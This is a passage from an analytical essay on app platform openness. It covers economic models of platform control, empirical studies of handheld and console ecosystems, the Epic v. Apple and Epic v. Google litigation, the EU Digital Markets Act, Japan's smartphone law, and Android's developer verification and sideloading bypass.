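Parker and Van Alstyne model part of the case for control mathematically. They compare a platform owner to someone in charge of a small economy, who can set terms that encourage invention but cannot order anyone to invent. The owner decides how much of its technology to give away and how long complementors may keep their additions to themselves before it absorbs them into the core, where everyone can build on them.

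Platform owners often build other people's innovations into their own products. Users of MakerBot's 3-D printers designed a part that fixed a flaw in the machine and that the faulty machine could still print. The company tested the design and made it official. Microsoft absorbed disk defragmentation, encryption, streaming media and web browsing into Windows. SAP, a business software company, publishes a plan of what it will leave to complementors for the next 18 to 24 months, after which it may build their features into its own product.

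The model has two rounds of invention. The table defines its variables and gives values for a hypothetical example, with money in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | What the owner could earn by selling the whole platform | 100 |
| σ | Share of the platform that the owner gives away | 16% |
| *k* | How much complementors can make from what they receive | 16 |
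| α | How slowly returns diminish as they receive more (between 0 and 1) | ½ |
| *v* | What one unit of complementors' output is worth to users | 1 |
| *t* | How long complementors keep exclusive rights | The owner chooses |
| δ | What a dollar received after time *t* is worth today | Depends on *t* |

In the first round, complementors turn the free part of the platform into *y*₁ = *k*(σ*V*)^α units of new software. The owner then absorbs that software and gives it away, and in the second round complementors use it to make *y*₂ = *k*(*y*₁)^α units. In the example, the owner gives away 16% of 100, so *y*₁ is 16 × √16 = 64 and *y*₂ is 16 × √64 = 128.

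The length of the exclusive rights affects the price. A user can buy a program now or wait until it becomes free. If she waits, she gets something worth δ*v* in today's money, so the most a complementor can charge is *p* = *v*(1 − δ). If the rights never expire, δ is 0 and the complementor can charge the full value. If they expire at once, δ is 1 and the price is zero. The owner takes half of complementors' revenue, so its profit is:

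(1 − σ)*V* + ½*p**y*₁ + δ × ½*p**y*₂

As the owner opens more of the platform, the first term shrinks because the owner has less left to sell, and the other two grow because complementors have more to work with. Longer rights raise the price of each program but delay the second round. When *y*₂ is larger than *y*₁, the best compromise is δ = ½(1 − *y*₁/*y*₂). Otherwise, the rights should never expire. In the example, δ is ¼ and the price is 0.75. The owner earns 84 from the platform, 24 from the first round and 12 from the second, or 120 in total.

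| Policy in the invented example | Owner's profit | Complementors' profit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platform | 100 | 0 |
| 16% open, rights expire at once | 84 | 0 |
| 16% open, rights never expire | 116 | 32 |
| 16% open, δ = ¼ | 120 | 36 |
| 100% open, with the owner's best δ | 81 | 81 |

Complementors do better when their rights expire than when they last forever, because they can build on the earlier work. The owner's best choice is to open about 14%, which earns it only slightly more than 120. As the last row shows, complementors would earn more than twice as much if the owner opened everything, but the owner would lose money.

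Parker and Van Alstyne find the same conflict between the owner and society. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would open more of the platform than the owner does and end complementors' rights sooner. They also show that when inventions are less likely to work, the owner opens less and lets complementors keep their rights longer. This last result should interest Zittrain's supporters, although the risk in the model is that a project will fail, and he was concerned with projects nobody had thought of.

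Under the formula, δ can never exceed ½, so the owner should always wait to absorb an invention until a future dollar has lost at least half its value. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that takes about seven years, and the example's δ of ¼ takes almost fourteen. SAP's period of 18 to 24 months would make sense only if the company discounted the future by about 35% a year or more. That rate may not be absurd for software, which dates quickly, but SAP's short period suggests that real owners absorb inventions sooner than is optimal in the model.

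Parker and Van Alstyne argue that complementors can be worse off building on an open standard that nobody controls, even though they would pay no royalties and would not have to give up their inventions. A complementor who publishes her code must lower her price, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Each would rather keep her code closed while the others publish, so nobody publishes. A platform owner who forces them all to share can raise everybody's profit. If α is ½ and four complementors share, each makes twice as much in the second round. At least 2^(1/α) complementors, or four in this case, must take part for the bargain to be worthwhile.

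Complementors may need a rule about sharing, but it need not come from a platform owner. Parker and Van Alstyne accept that a standards body could impose one, and that people who expect to deal with each other indefinitely may cooperate without being forced. The Linux licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. Parker and Van Alstyne point out that developers added more to Windows than to Linux in the 1990s. However, Windows had far more users, which would attract developers whoever owned it.

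The model also leaves out much of what people mean by control. It has no bad apps, since every unit of software is worth the same to users, so it cannot show that review improves quality. In fact, Parker and Van Alstyne praise contracts that let developers build without first revealing their ideas to the owner, which is close to what Zittrain wanted. They also assume that the owner makes one offer and keeps to it, whereas the owner of a contingently generative platform can change the terms later. (Cisco, SAP and Microsoft, all of which appear in the paper as examples, helped to fund the work.)

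### Granting access and giving up control

An owner can open a platform in two different ways. It can let outsiders build things that work with the platform while keeping the technology and deciding how it develops, or it can give up control of the technology itself. Sony and Handspring, for example, sold pocket organisers that ran Palm's operating system, but Palm still owned the system. By contrast, a group of phone makers jointly owned Symbian, so no single manufacturer could decide its future.

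In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau (2010) compared granting outsiders access to a platform with giving up control of it, using data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. Granting independent hardware makers more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Also giving up control sped up development further, but the additional effect was about a tenth as large.

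This is good evidence that an owner can get most of the benefit without giving up control of its technology. It also fits Zittrain's view that Windows could be generative even though Microsoft kept the source code private. But it does not show that giving up control is harmful, since the additional effect of doing so was still positive. The outsiders were also hardware companies that had to design and manufacture a device, whereas a student with an idea for an app needs much less from the owner and is much less able to negotiate for it.

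Owners chose their own policies, so the effect of a policy is hard to separate from the reasons for choosing it. For example, a company may open its system because it already sees demand for new devices. With only 21 systems, a few unusual companies could also greatly change the estimates.

### What happened when app makers multiplied

In *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom?*, Boudreau (2012) turned to software, using sales records from Handango, a website that handled roughly half of the trade in apps for handheld computers. The records covered 28,960 titles by 5,973 producers on eight platforms from November 1999 to December 2004. Most of the producers were individuals or small groups.

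He wanted to know how additional producers affect a platform, but producers also join platforms that are doing well for other reasons. To separate the two effects, he used changes in the American job market for programmers. When ordinary software work was scarce, more people tried writing handheld apps. A $1,000 increase in programmers' average pay was associated with about nine fewer producers on each platform. Handheld software was under 1% of the information technology sector, so it could hardly have affected wages across the industry.

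Each extra producer added about 1.5 "varieties" of software. This is weaker support for letting everyone in than it sounds, because the measure makes such a result almost certain. Boudreau counted the genres in which each producer sold something and added up the totals, so a new producer with another solitaire game added one variety even if the platform already had fifty such games. Counting titles gave similar results, but that does not show how different the titles were either. The more informative finding is that existing producers hardly changed how many genres they worked in, so a platform that wanted a wider selection had to bring in more producers.

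Boudreau also measured how long producers took to release new versions of their existing programs, which averaged about six months. New rivals in the same genre slowed these updates, which suggests that producers had less reason to invest when they had to share the market. New producers in other genres seemed to speed updates up, presumably because a better selection attracted more users to the platform, but this effect was smaller than the slowdown. In his strictest test, which compared each title only with its own earlier versions, the slowdown from close rivals was about half as large but still clear. The benefit from other genres fell by two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

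Slower updates may not mean less effort. Larger producers also took longer, and Boudreau suggests that their products may have been more complex. He found that titles from later arrivals sold much worse, even when he compared only the bestsellers from each year's newcomers. On the three leading platforms, no late arrival got a program into the top 100. These results weaken the case for expecting a steady flow of hits from newcomers, but the pattern has not held everywhere. Instagram, for example, appeared on the iPhone two years after the App Store opened.

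Boudreau's results show what crowding does, but not whether an owner should limit entry. He did not test such limits, and he chose a period when owners had opened their platforms in a fairly stable way and rarely interfered in the market for apps. An owner who tries to prevent crowding also has to decide whom to turn away, and may choose badly or in its own interest. The platforms he studied already had an average of about 860 producers each, and Boudreau warns that a new platform with only a few might gain from every arrival.

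### Console games over time

Cennamo and Santaló studied the question of timing, using data on games for several consoles. They treated generativity as the console's capacity to attract varied games from independent studios, and examined how it affected users' satisfaction. They expected two opposing effects. A wide range of new games can raise the console's reputation and persuade studios to invest in it, but this variety also makes free riding easier.

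The positive effect was stronger early in a console's life. As the console matured and competition from rival systems increased, free riding became the stronger effect. More generativity was then associated with lower average satisfaction and more variation between games, and studios invested less in development and marketing. Cennamo and Santaló estimate that free riding cost first-rate games about $36.5 million each on average in total revenue and cut the console's market share by about 3.3%. They advise platform owners to be permissive at first and tighten their gatekeeping later.

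Console makers already approve games, yet Cennamo and Santaló still found free riding, so having a gatekeeper is not enough to prevent it. Stricter approval might, but evidence that more games can hurt a mature console does not show that a particular rule would help. The $36.5 million is a loss to the makers of the best games. Customers may have kept some of that money or spent it on other studios' games, so the figure does not measure the harm to users or to innovation generally.

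The advice to tighten up later also closely resembles the pattern Zittrain feared. A young platform needs complementors, so its owner has good reason to treat them well. By the time the platform matures, complementors have spent years learning its tools and have customers there, which makes it harder for them to leave. An owner who tightens the rules at that point may be trying to improve quality or to take advantage of them, and the timing would be the same in either case.

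At the six shopping companies that Fürstenau and colleagues studied, generativity tended to bring growth in users, but growth could also bring new components, an effect they call "inverse generativity". If popular platforms attract contributors because they are popular, a researcher who compares large platforms with small ones may overestimate the effect of their rules. Fürstenau and colleagues also cite earlier research that identified 30 separate tools and rules through which Apple and its developers deal with each other, from app distribution to subscription payments. An owner can loosen some of these while tightening others, so a single measure of openness like Parker and Van Alstyne's σ leaves out much of what complementors face.

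### Uses that nobody foresaw

Zittrain's claim was mainly about unexpected uses, which the statistical studies are poorly suited to finding. Handango sorted programs into categories such as games, medical software and databases, and the list did not change during the five years that Boudreau studied, so a completely new kind of program had no category of its own. Any such program may well have been among the almost half of titles with no specified genre, which Boudreau left out of his tests of competition within and between genres.

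Rare successes are also hard to study with averages. If, hypothetically, one program in 30,000 created a new use as important as the spreadsheet's, a sample of 28,960 titles would have about a 38% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contained one, that program would count as a single title and barely affect the average. The statistics would therefore not distinguish a platform owner who rejected it from one who rejected a bad game.

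More recent research still concentrates on participation. *Strategic openness* (2026) examines how owners can attract more complementors, and considers the variety of categories on the platform as one of three influences. The question is sensible for a company that wants to grow, but a platform can attract many complementors while excluding the few that might replace it.

Those few matter because an app sometimes becomes a platform itself. The web browser began as a program that people installed on their PCs, and companies later built shops, mail services and word processors that ran inside it. If an operating system's owner had kept browsers out, a researcher counting programs would have found at most one category missing and could not have counted the websites and online services that never appeared. All the studies of handhelds and consoles have this problem, because their data cover only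 platforms that existed and products that reached the market.

Researchers could learn more by studying the features that platform owners adopted from outside developers. Microsoft added some features to Windows that outsiders had made first, which suggests that even a rich and capable owner had not thought of them or had not considered them worth the trouble. For each feature, researchers could ask whether the first version would have met another platform's rules at the time. A browser needed no review to run on Windows, for example, while the early App Store allowed only limited browsers.

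## The case for opening platforms by law

Zittrain expected platforms to close because users would want safety. Many competition lawyers, regulators and rival companies have a simpler explanation, that owners close their platforms because it is profitable and no competitor can stop them. If this explanation is right, better security would not bring openness back, and the law would have to require it.

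### Zittrain's rule against bait and switch

Zittrain himself proposed one such rule in 2008, which he called "API neutrality", after network neutrality. Under this rule, a company that attracts outside developers with an open API would have to keep offering the API to all of them on equal terms after it succeeds, at least if it comes to dominate its market. Google, for example, could not invite people to build on its maps and later cut off only those who had become competitors.

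Zittrain started from the fact that antitrust law was harder on a company that had opened its platform than on one that had kept it closed. American courts found that Microsoft had abused its monopoly in PC operating systems to favour its own browser, and Microsoft then had to treat outside software fairly. A dominant console maker that had never let in outside code would have had no such duty. Zittrain did not want to force TiVo open, since nobody had built anything expecting it to be open. He worried about the owner that welcomes outsiders, uses their work to dominate a market and then shuts them out. Bill Gates had called the Xbox "a general purpose computer", and under Zittrain's rule Microsoft could have kept it closed forever, but could not have opened it and later closed it again.

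Zittrain found support in older law. If a landowner lets people cross his field for years without objecting, they may acquire a right of way, and someone who leads others to rely on his conduct can owe them something even without a contract. Zittrain acknowledged that the comparison is weaker if the owner announced from the start that permission was temporary, as Google did with its maps. He answered mainly that a service built on Google Maps cannot easily switch to another company's maps.

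*The Problem with API Neutrality* (2012), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, described API neutrality as net neutrality for the code layer. But a company that can never close its platform may decide not to open it. Apple might have stuck to web pages in 2008 if opening the App Store had been irrevocable. Applying the rule only to dominant companies reduces this problem, since a young platform could still change course, but an ambitious company would presumably expect the rule to apply to it eventually.

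### Why closure pays

In most of the world, the App Store is the only practical way to put a program on an iPhone, so developers who want to reach iPhone owners have to accept Apple's terms. Apple's standard commission on digital purchases is 30%, though many small developers pay 15%. In an ordinary market, developers would move to a cheaper store. They can't easily leave the App Store because their customers choose phones for the camera or the price, and hardly anyone will switch phones to save three dollars on a game.

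Many users do not know that they are paying more, because Apple long banned "steering", or telling people inside an app about a cheaper offer elsewhere. The owner may also compete with the developers who sell apps on its platform. Spotify owes Apple a commission on subscriptions it sells through Apple's payment system, while Apple Music pays no such commission to a competitor. An owner can also rank its own apps higher or reserve some of the phone's functions for its own products, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing.

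A platform owner's restrictions are likely to be strictest where the danger is greatest if its motive is security, and where the most money is at stake if it is protecting its income. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive an owner has, but a lawsuit forced Apple to hand over the documents in which its staff had discussed the question.

### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment option to its game Fortnite. Apple and Google removed Fortnite from their stores, and Epic sued them both. In 2021 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled mostly for Apple. She found that Apple had not violated federal antitrust law, but that its ban on steering users to other ways of paying broke state law (Lyons, 2026). She ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other payment options.

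The order took effect in January 2024. Apple had considered two ways to comply. It could charge no commission on linked purchases but tightly restrict the links, or charge a 27% commission and relax most of the restrictions. It instead combined the 27% commission with the restrictions. These details come from a December 2025 opinion by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which Apple (2026) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court.

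Apple knew that developers would pay more than 3% to process payments themselves, so a link would cost them more than the 30% they already paid. It also studied "breakage", the share of buyers who give up when a purchase becomes inconvenient, and calculated how much breakage would make links unprofitable. To see how the two work together, suppose a game sells an item for $10 and outside payment processing costs 50 cents. The developer keeps $7 if the sale goes through Apple's system.

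| Apple's commission on a linked purchase | Developer keeps | Share of buyers who can give up before the link loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Apple's 2024 rule) | $6.80 | None |
| 15% (Apple's 2026 proposal) | $8.00 | 12.5% |
| 0% (the US at present) | $9.50 | 26% |

At a 27% commission, a developer loses money by using the link even if every buyer completes the purchase. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that any developer had used the links and paid the commission.

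Apple said it restricted the links to protect users' privacy and security. The trial judge called this a pretext, and the appeals judges saw no clear error in her finding. Apple staff had chosen the words "external website" for a warning screen because they sounded scary, yet apps that sold physical goods, on which Apple takes no commission, did not have to show a warning. Apple also banned links that logged the user in automatically, saying they could leak private information, but allowed such links for other purposes. Apple applied the restrictions where its commission was at stake, as the competition explanation predicts.

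This evidence is unusually direct, but it concerns payment links. In the original case, the courts accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple to control which apps people could install. Even if Apple was insincere about payments, its concern about malware could be sincere.

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and banned it from charging any fee on linked purchases. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but thought a permanent ban on all fees went too far. Once the judge had approved an amount, Apple could charge for costs genuinely necessary to coordinate the links, plus some compensation for the intellectual property the links directly used. Apple tried to delay this step, but Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours* reports that the delay lasted only about a day. In August 2026 Apple asked to charge 15% on standard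 apps and 10% or 5% for qualifying programmes, according to iClarified's *Apple Seeks Court Approval for 15% Commission on External App Purchases* (2026). Tsai's *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (2026) quotes a news report that a fee limited to direct costs would be zero, but Apple argued that this would ignore the value it gives developers.

The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal. It will consider whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). The justices could therefore decide the case without considering how open an app store should be. American developers pay Apple nothing on linked purchases in the meantime. A win for Apple could bring back its old commissions of 27% and 12%, according to a report quoted by Tsai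 (2026) in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) gives January 11, 2027 as the date for oral argument. Epic's supporters include 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft, according to Levytam (2026) in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*.

### Epic v. Google

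Google had always let Android owners install apps from outside its own store, but it did much worse in court than Apple. In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly over Android apps. Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling rival stores, and had tried to hide this.

In October 2024, Judge James Donato imposed a more ambitious remedy on Google than Apple ever faced. He required Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and let them offer Google Play's whole catalogue for several years. The catalogue is meant to give new stores enough apps to attract users and, in turn, the developers who would not join without them.

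An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. That autumn Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would have avoided the biggest changes, and it emerged that they had also agreed to an $800 million partnership. Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, told the court that the settlement was unlikely to let competitors overcome Google Play's advantage soon enough (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026. Google said it would carry rival stores in the US from July 22 and share each developer's apps with them unless the developer opted out (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*).

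On August 13 Donato checked how well this was working. Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and found only shops such as Walmart. Anyone who found a rival store had to press "View" before an "Install" button appeared, a step that ordinary apps did not require. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, reports that Donato gave Google a week to fix both problems and wanted the search to work even for phrases that were "only 70 percent properly phrased". Anyone regulating a platform will face the same difficulty, because an owner can obey an order to allow something and still make it so tedious that few people bother.

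By October, Liu and Gedlu (2026) were telling Android users in *Challengers Approach* that they might already have noticed the rival stores. But the order applies only in the US, and the stores must meet Google's security and policy requirements, as Brome (2026) notes in *Google Relents on Third-Party App Stores in the US*. Outside the US, Google is introducing its own programme of registered app stores.

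The two cases repeat the oddity that Zittrain noticed in 2008. Apple never allowed rival stores on the iPhone and kept the right to exclude them, while Google advertised an open system, then undermined it, and lost. The comparison is imperfect because a judge decided Apple's case and a jury decided Google's, and the two courts defined the markets differently. But a company designing a new platform could reasonably conclude that keeping it closed from the start is safer.

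### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids this problem because it applies to companies based on their size, regardless of what they once promised developers. Antitrust cases, including one over Android, had each taken years, so the EU decided to set duties in advance. The law covers "gatekeepers", large firms that others must go through to reach users. The European Commission, which enforces the law, presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover (The News International, *Apple loses legal challenge against EU Big Tech rules*, 2026).

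Four of the duties matter most here.

| Duty | What the gatekeeper must do | Security exception in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Let developers promote outside offers to their users free of charge | None |
| App installation | Let users install outside apps and app stores | Measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the device or operating system |
| Interoperability | Give other companies' products free access to the functions that its own products use | Measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system and its features |
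| Ranking | Rank other companies' products by the same rules as its own | None |

Interoperability means products from different makers can work together and use the same functions. For instance, a watch made by a company other than Apple might need to show messages that arrive on an iPhone.

Apple had to comply from March 2024. It began to allow rival stores in the EU, but it still checked every app in them through a process it calls notarisation. At first it also required anyone opening a store to provide a €1 million letter of credit. Developers who chose the new terms paid a "core technology fee" of 50 cents for each yearly installation after the first million. The developer of a free app with ten million users would have owed €4.5 million a year, although Apple soon exempted developers with no revenue.

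In March 2025 the Commission issued two decisions on how Apple must meet its interoperability duty. One listed nine functions, such as notifications and fast pairing, that Apple had to share with makers of watches, headphones and other devices. The other set deadlines and procedures for answering developers' requests. In April the Commission fined Apple €500 million, about 0.15% of its annual revenue, for restricting steering. Apple challenged the interoperability decisions and the fine in court. In June it announced new terms that would replace the fee for each installation with a 5% commission.

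Apple also challenged its status as a gatekeeper, arguing that its App Stores for different devices were separate services. On July 8, 2026, the EU's General Court disagreed because all of them connect developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple could still appeal to the EU's highest court on points of law. Budington (2026), in *European Court*, welcomed the ruling for the digital rights group EFF, arguing that interoperability lets users decide which product serves them best. The judgment does not settle the separate cases over the fine and the 2025 interoperability decisions. Meta and ByteDance have also challenged the law, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026).

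### Japan's smartphone act

Japan passed a narrower law in June 2024, which took full effect on December 18, 2025. It covers smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. The regulator, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, applied it to Apple and Google, which must allow rival app stores and payment systems and let other companies use phone functions on equal terms. The fine for breaking the main prohibitions is 20% of the relevant sales in Japan.

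Platform owners have more room to refuse in Japan than in the EU. They can restrict outside software to protect security, privacy or children, among other reasons, if no less restrictive measure would work. The law also does not require Apple to let people install apps directly from websites. Apple responded by allowing rival stores with notarised apps and announced a 5% commission on sales in them. For purchases through a web link in an App Store app, the usual commission was 15%. Apple later proposed the same commission in the United States, so it may have used Japan as a model for a tolerable compromise.

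### The owners' objections

Apple mainly objects that openness exposes users to harm that its review would have stopped. In February 2025 a pornography app appeared in AltStore PAL, an independent European store, and Apple complained that the law had forced it to allow such apps. Apple's argument about interoperability is stronger, since a company whose watch can display an iPhone's notifications may also be able to read them. Apple said in 2024 that Meta had made 15 requests for access to its technology, and that granting them all could let Meta see people's messages, photos and calls. Meta replied that Apple invokes privacy whenever someone accuses it of anticompetitive behaviour.

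The Commission answers that Apple may still protect the integrity of its system, and that European data protection law applies to whoever receives the data. The FCC gave AT&T much the same answer in the Carterfone case. The answer is a good one for malware but less reassuring about data, because regulators usually discover misuse after it happens, whereas Apple can prevent it by refusing access.

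Apple and Google also object that the rules take away what they invested in. Apple told the Ninth Circuit that a ban on commissions was an unconstitutional taking of its property. The judges replied that Apple still earned money from selling iPhones and from purchases inside apps. They added that Apple could hardly have built the iPhone expecting commissions on linked purchases, because it had never allowed such purchases. That settles the legal claim, but the economic objection still has some force, because a company has less reason to invent something if it expects to have to share it for free.

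### What has changed so far

Some evidence on this last point comes from Europe. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American release. Live translation through AirPods came in December 2025, about three months late, and at the end of that year Europeans still could not control an iPhone from a Mac's screen. Apple blamed the DMA, while the Commission said that nothing in the law prevented Apple from launching the features. Both can be true, because Apple could have launched them by sharing the underlying functions with competitors. Apple also planned to stop copying Wi-Fi passwords from iPhones to its own watches in the EU rather than offer other watch makers an equivalent, as the law would have required, which suggests that an owner can satisfy a duty of equal treatment by making its own product worse.

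Rival stores have grown slowly. Epic reported about 29 million mobile installations of its store by the end of 2024, across Android worldwide and iPhones in the EU. This was well short of its target, which Epic blamed on the installation process. When Apple shortened that process in 2025, Epic said the share of Europeans who gave up partway fell from about 65% to 25%. Epic has an obvious interest in these numbers, but they fit Apple's own study of breakage. Another store, Setapp Mobile, announced that it would close in February 2026 because Apple's terms were complicated and kept changing.

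Fees have fallen, but this has not clearly lowered prices for customers. iClarified's *Google Opens Play Store to Alternative Payments Under Epic Settlement* (2026) reports that Google introduced new service fees and other ways to pay in major markets in June 2026, before the settlement collapsed. The consulting firm Analysis Group studied European developers whose commissions fell by about ten percentage points when they moved to Apple's new terms, and found that they had not lowered the price of more than 90% of their products. Apple paid for the study. It had also hired Analysis Group to justify the 27% commission in the United States, and Gonzalez Rogers called Apple's reliance on that earlier report "a sham" because Apple had picked the rate about six months before the report's date.

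Even if the European figures are right, they say less than Apple suggests. Suppose a developer sells *q*(*p*) copies at price *p*, each copy costs *c* to supply, and the store takes a share *f*. The developer's profit is:

((1 − *f*)*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*)

An extra copy of an app or a virtual sword costs almost nothing to supply, so *c* is close to zero and the profit is (1 − *f*) × *p* × *q*(*p*). The fee reduces the profit by the same proportion at every price, so the price that earned the most before the fee was cut still earns the most afterwards. Economists would therefore expect many app prices to stay the same, at least until the higher profits attract competitors. Prices should fall more for products such as music subscriptions, where the seller must pay someone else for each customer.

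### Generativity or a transfer between companies

If prices stay the same, a lower fee immediately moves money from Apple or Google to developers. The largest developers gain most, and these are companies like Epic, Spotify and Microsoft rather than amateurs. The $800 million partnership between Epic and Google also shows how easily two large companies can make a deal that suits them both, whether or not it helps anyone else.

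Lower fees can still encourage new software. In the earlier example, a program costs $200,000 to write and one phone owner in a hundred will buy it for $2. Its author needs a market of about 14.3 million phone owners to break even with a 30% commission, but about 11.8 million with 15%, so some programs for smaller audiences become worth writing. A lower commission makes little difference to developers who give their software away, and none to those whose apps Apple has rejected.

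Rival stores help such people more than cheaper ones do. AltStore PAL carried programs that Apple had long kept out of the App Store, including one for downloading files with BitTorrent, a file-sharing method. This is evidence for the rules, since Zittrain had complained that file-sharing programs, among others, were missing from the iPhone. But in 2025 Apple withdrew its notarisation of the BitTorrent program iTorrent, citing rules about government sanctions, and people could no longer get it from AltStore PAL. Whether or not that decision was justified, Apple could still remove an app from a competitor's store, so even the rival stores were only contingently generative.

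Platform owners keep a veto elsewhere too. Google can set security and policy conditions for the stores it carries, and Japan's law gives owners several grounds for refusing. These rules change who chooses the apps and give developers a second chance when one store rejects them, but none lets apps through unfiltered, as Zittrain's 2008 definition of generativity requires.

The interoperability duties may do more for generativity than the rules on fees and stores, because they give outsiders functions they could not build themselves. In 2025 Eric Migicovsky, the founder of the smartwatch maker Pebble, complained that his new watches could not reply to an iPhone user's text messages, although an Apple Watch could. Lower fees would not have solved this problem. However, the Commission's list is based on what Apple's own products already do, so an inventor with a new use for a phone's sensors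 has to request access and wait for an answer.

Browsers could get around much of this, since nobody has to approve a web page. But Apple had required every iPhone browser to use Apple's engine, the software that displays pages and determines what they can do. It dropped this requirement in the EU in 2024, but imposed conditions that browser makers disliked. Open Web Advocacy, a group of web developers, reported in mid-2025 that no company had yet released an iPhone browser with a different engine.

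A regulator who wanted unfiltered contributions could require phone makers to let people install uncertified apps after a warning, as Apple does on the Mac. The DMA's text leaves this possible, because a platform owner may restrict installation only as far as strictly necessary. Whether compulsory certification passes that test depends on how much harm it prevents that a warning would not.

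## Does restricting app installation make users safer?

Android long relied on warnings. By default it installed apps only from Google's store, but users could change that. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge 2020) explains that since 2017 users have had to give each program, such as a browser, separate permission to install apps. Google is now adding a check on who wrote the app. This is the closest current test of Zittrain's forecast, because Google is partly closing an open system and gives security as the reason.

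### How developer verification works

Every Android app has an identifying name and a digital signature that its developer makes with a secret key. A phone accepts an update only if the name and key match those of the installed version. A match shows that both versions come from the same source, but not who that source is.

Under the new rule, developers must tell Google who they are and register their apps' names and keys. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, an ordinary account requires government ID and a $25 fee. When someone installs an app, a Google service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it. This check does not examine the app itself. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared it to an airport ID check, which is separate from the screening of bags. The rule is meant to stop developers from quickly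 returning under a new name after Google takes down their harmful apps.

The check applies to "certified" devices, which ship with Google's services, if they run Android 7 or newer. Versions of Android without those services, such as LineageOS, are unaffected (Sharma, *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*, 2026). Few people use these versions. F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps, estimates that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026).

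Google changed the plan several times.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google announces that from September 2026 all apps installed on certified devices in four countries must come from verified developers |
| March 2026 | Google describes a way for users to bypass the check |
| June 2026 | Google limits the first phase to apps from seven stores, including its own and Samsung's |
| August 2026 | The bypass starts to reach phones |
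| September 30, 2026 | The first phase takes effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand |
| January 2027 | The global rollout is due to begin with the same seven distributors, then extend to every source of apps over several months |

Sideloading means installing an app from outside the device's official app store. The first phase does not cover sideloaded apps that people download directly from a website, so someone in Brazil who installs an app this way will not yet notice any difference. Google has started with the stores, although it justifies the rule mainly by the danger of downloads from elsewhere.

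### The bypass

Google built the bypass around one kind of fraud. A caller frightens the victim with talk of legal trouble or a relative in danger, stays on the line, and talks them through switching off their phone's protections. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains how each step is supposed to interrupt this:

1. The owner turns on the phone's developer options, a menu meant for programmers, and then the setting for unverified developers. Nobody is likely to do this by accident.
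2. The owner enters the screen lock and confirms that nobody is coaching them.
3. The phone restarts, which ends any call and cuts off anyone watching the screen remotely.
4. The owner waits 24 hours, which gives them time to calm down or ask someone for advice.
5. The owner returns to the setting, confirms their identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and allows unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely.

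The phone still shows a warning before each installation, with an "Install anyway" button. Updates need the bypass too, so an owner who turns it off stops getting new versions of unregistered apps. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports that Google does this because a harmless app could later receive a malicious update. That can happen, but blocking updates also blocks security fixes.

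Android Debug Bridge, a programmer's tool that installs apps on a phone from a computer, requires neither registration nor a wait. Students and hobbyists can also get a free account without showing ID, but may share their apps with no more than 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). With such an account, Peter Tattam could have given Trumpet Winsock to his colleagues in Tasmania, but not to the public.

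The bypass is a bit like Zittrain's two-mode computer, since both protect most people by default and leave room for experiments. But his Red PC was meant to contain the damage if an experiment went wrong. Android partly isolates apps from one another, but it has no separate compartment to reset, and an unverified app runs on the same phone as the owner's bank app and can ask to read their messages. Zittrain's user could also switch modes at once, whereas an Android owner has to wait a day the first time. Google's version does better at protecting someone who is being manipulated over the phone, though, since that person could have been talked into putting a bad program on the Green PC.

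### What Google's figures measure

Frey wrote in 2025 that Google had found "over 50 times more malware" from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (March 2026) gave the figure as over 90 times. Neither post includes a method or a definition of malware. It is also unclear whether Google compared the number of harmful apps, how often people installed them, or the share of installations that were harmful.

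Suppose people install 10,000 apps from a store, of which 10 are harmful, and 100 from websites, of which 5 are harmful. Each download from a website is then 50 times as risky, but websites account for only half as many harmful installations as the store. The increase from 50 to 90 does not necessarily mean that sideloading became more dangerous, because Google also changed the wording from "internet-sideloaded" to "sideloaded" sources and may have counted different things.

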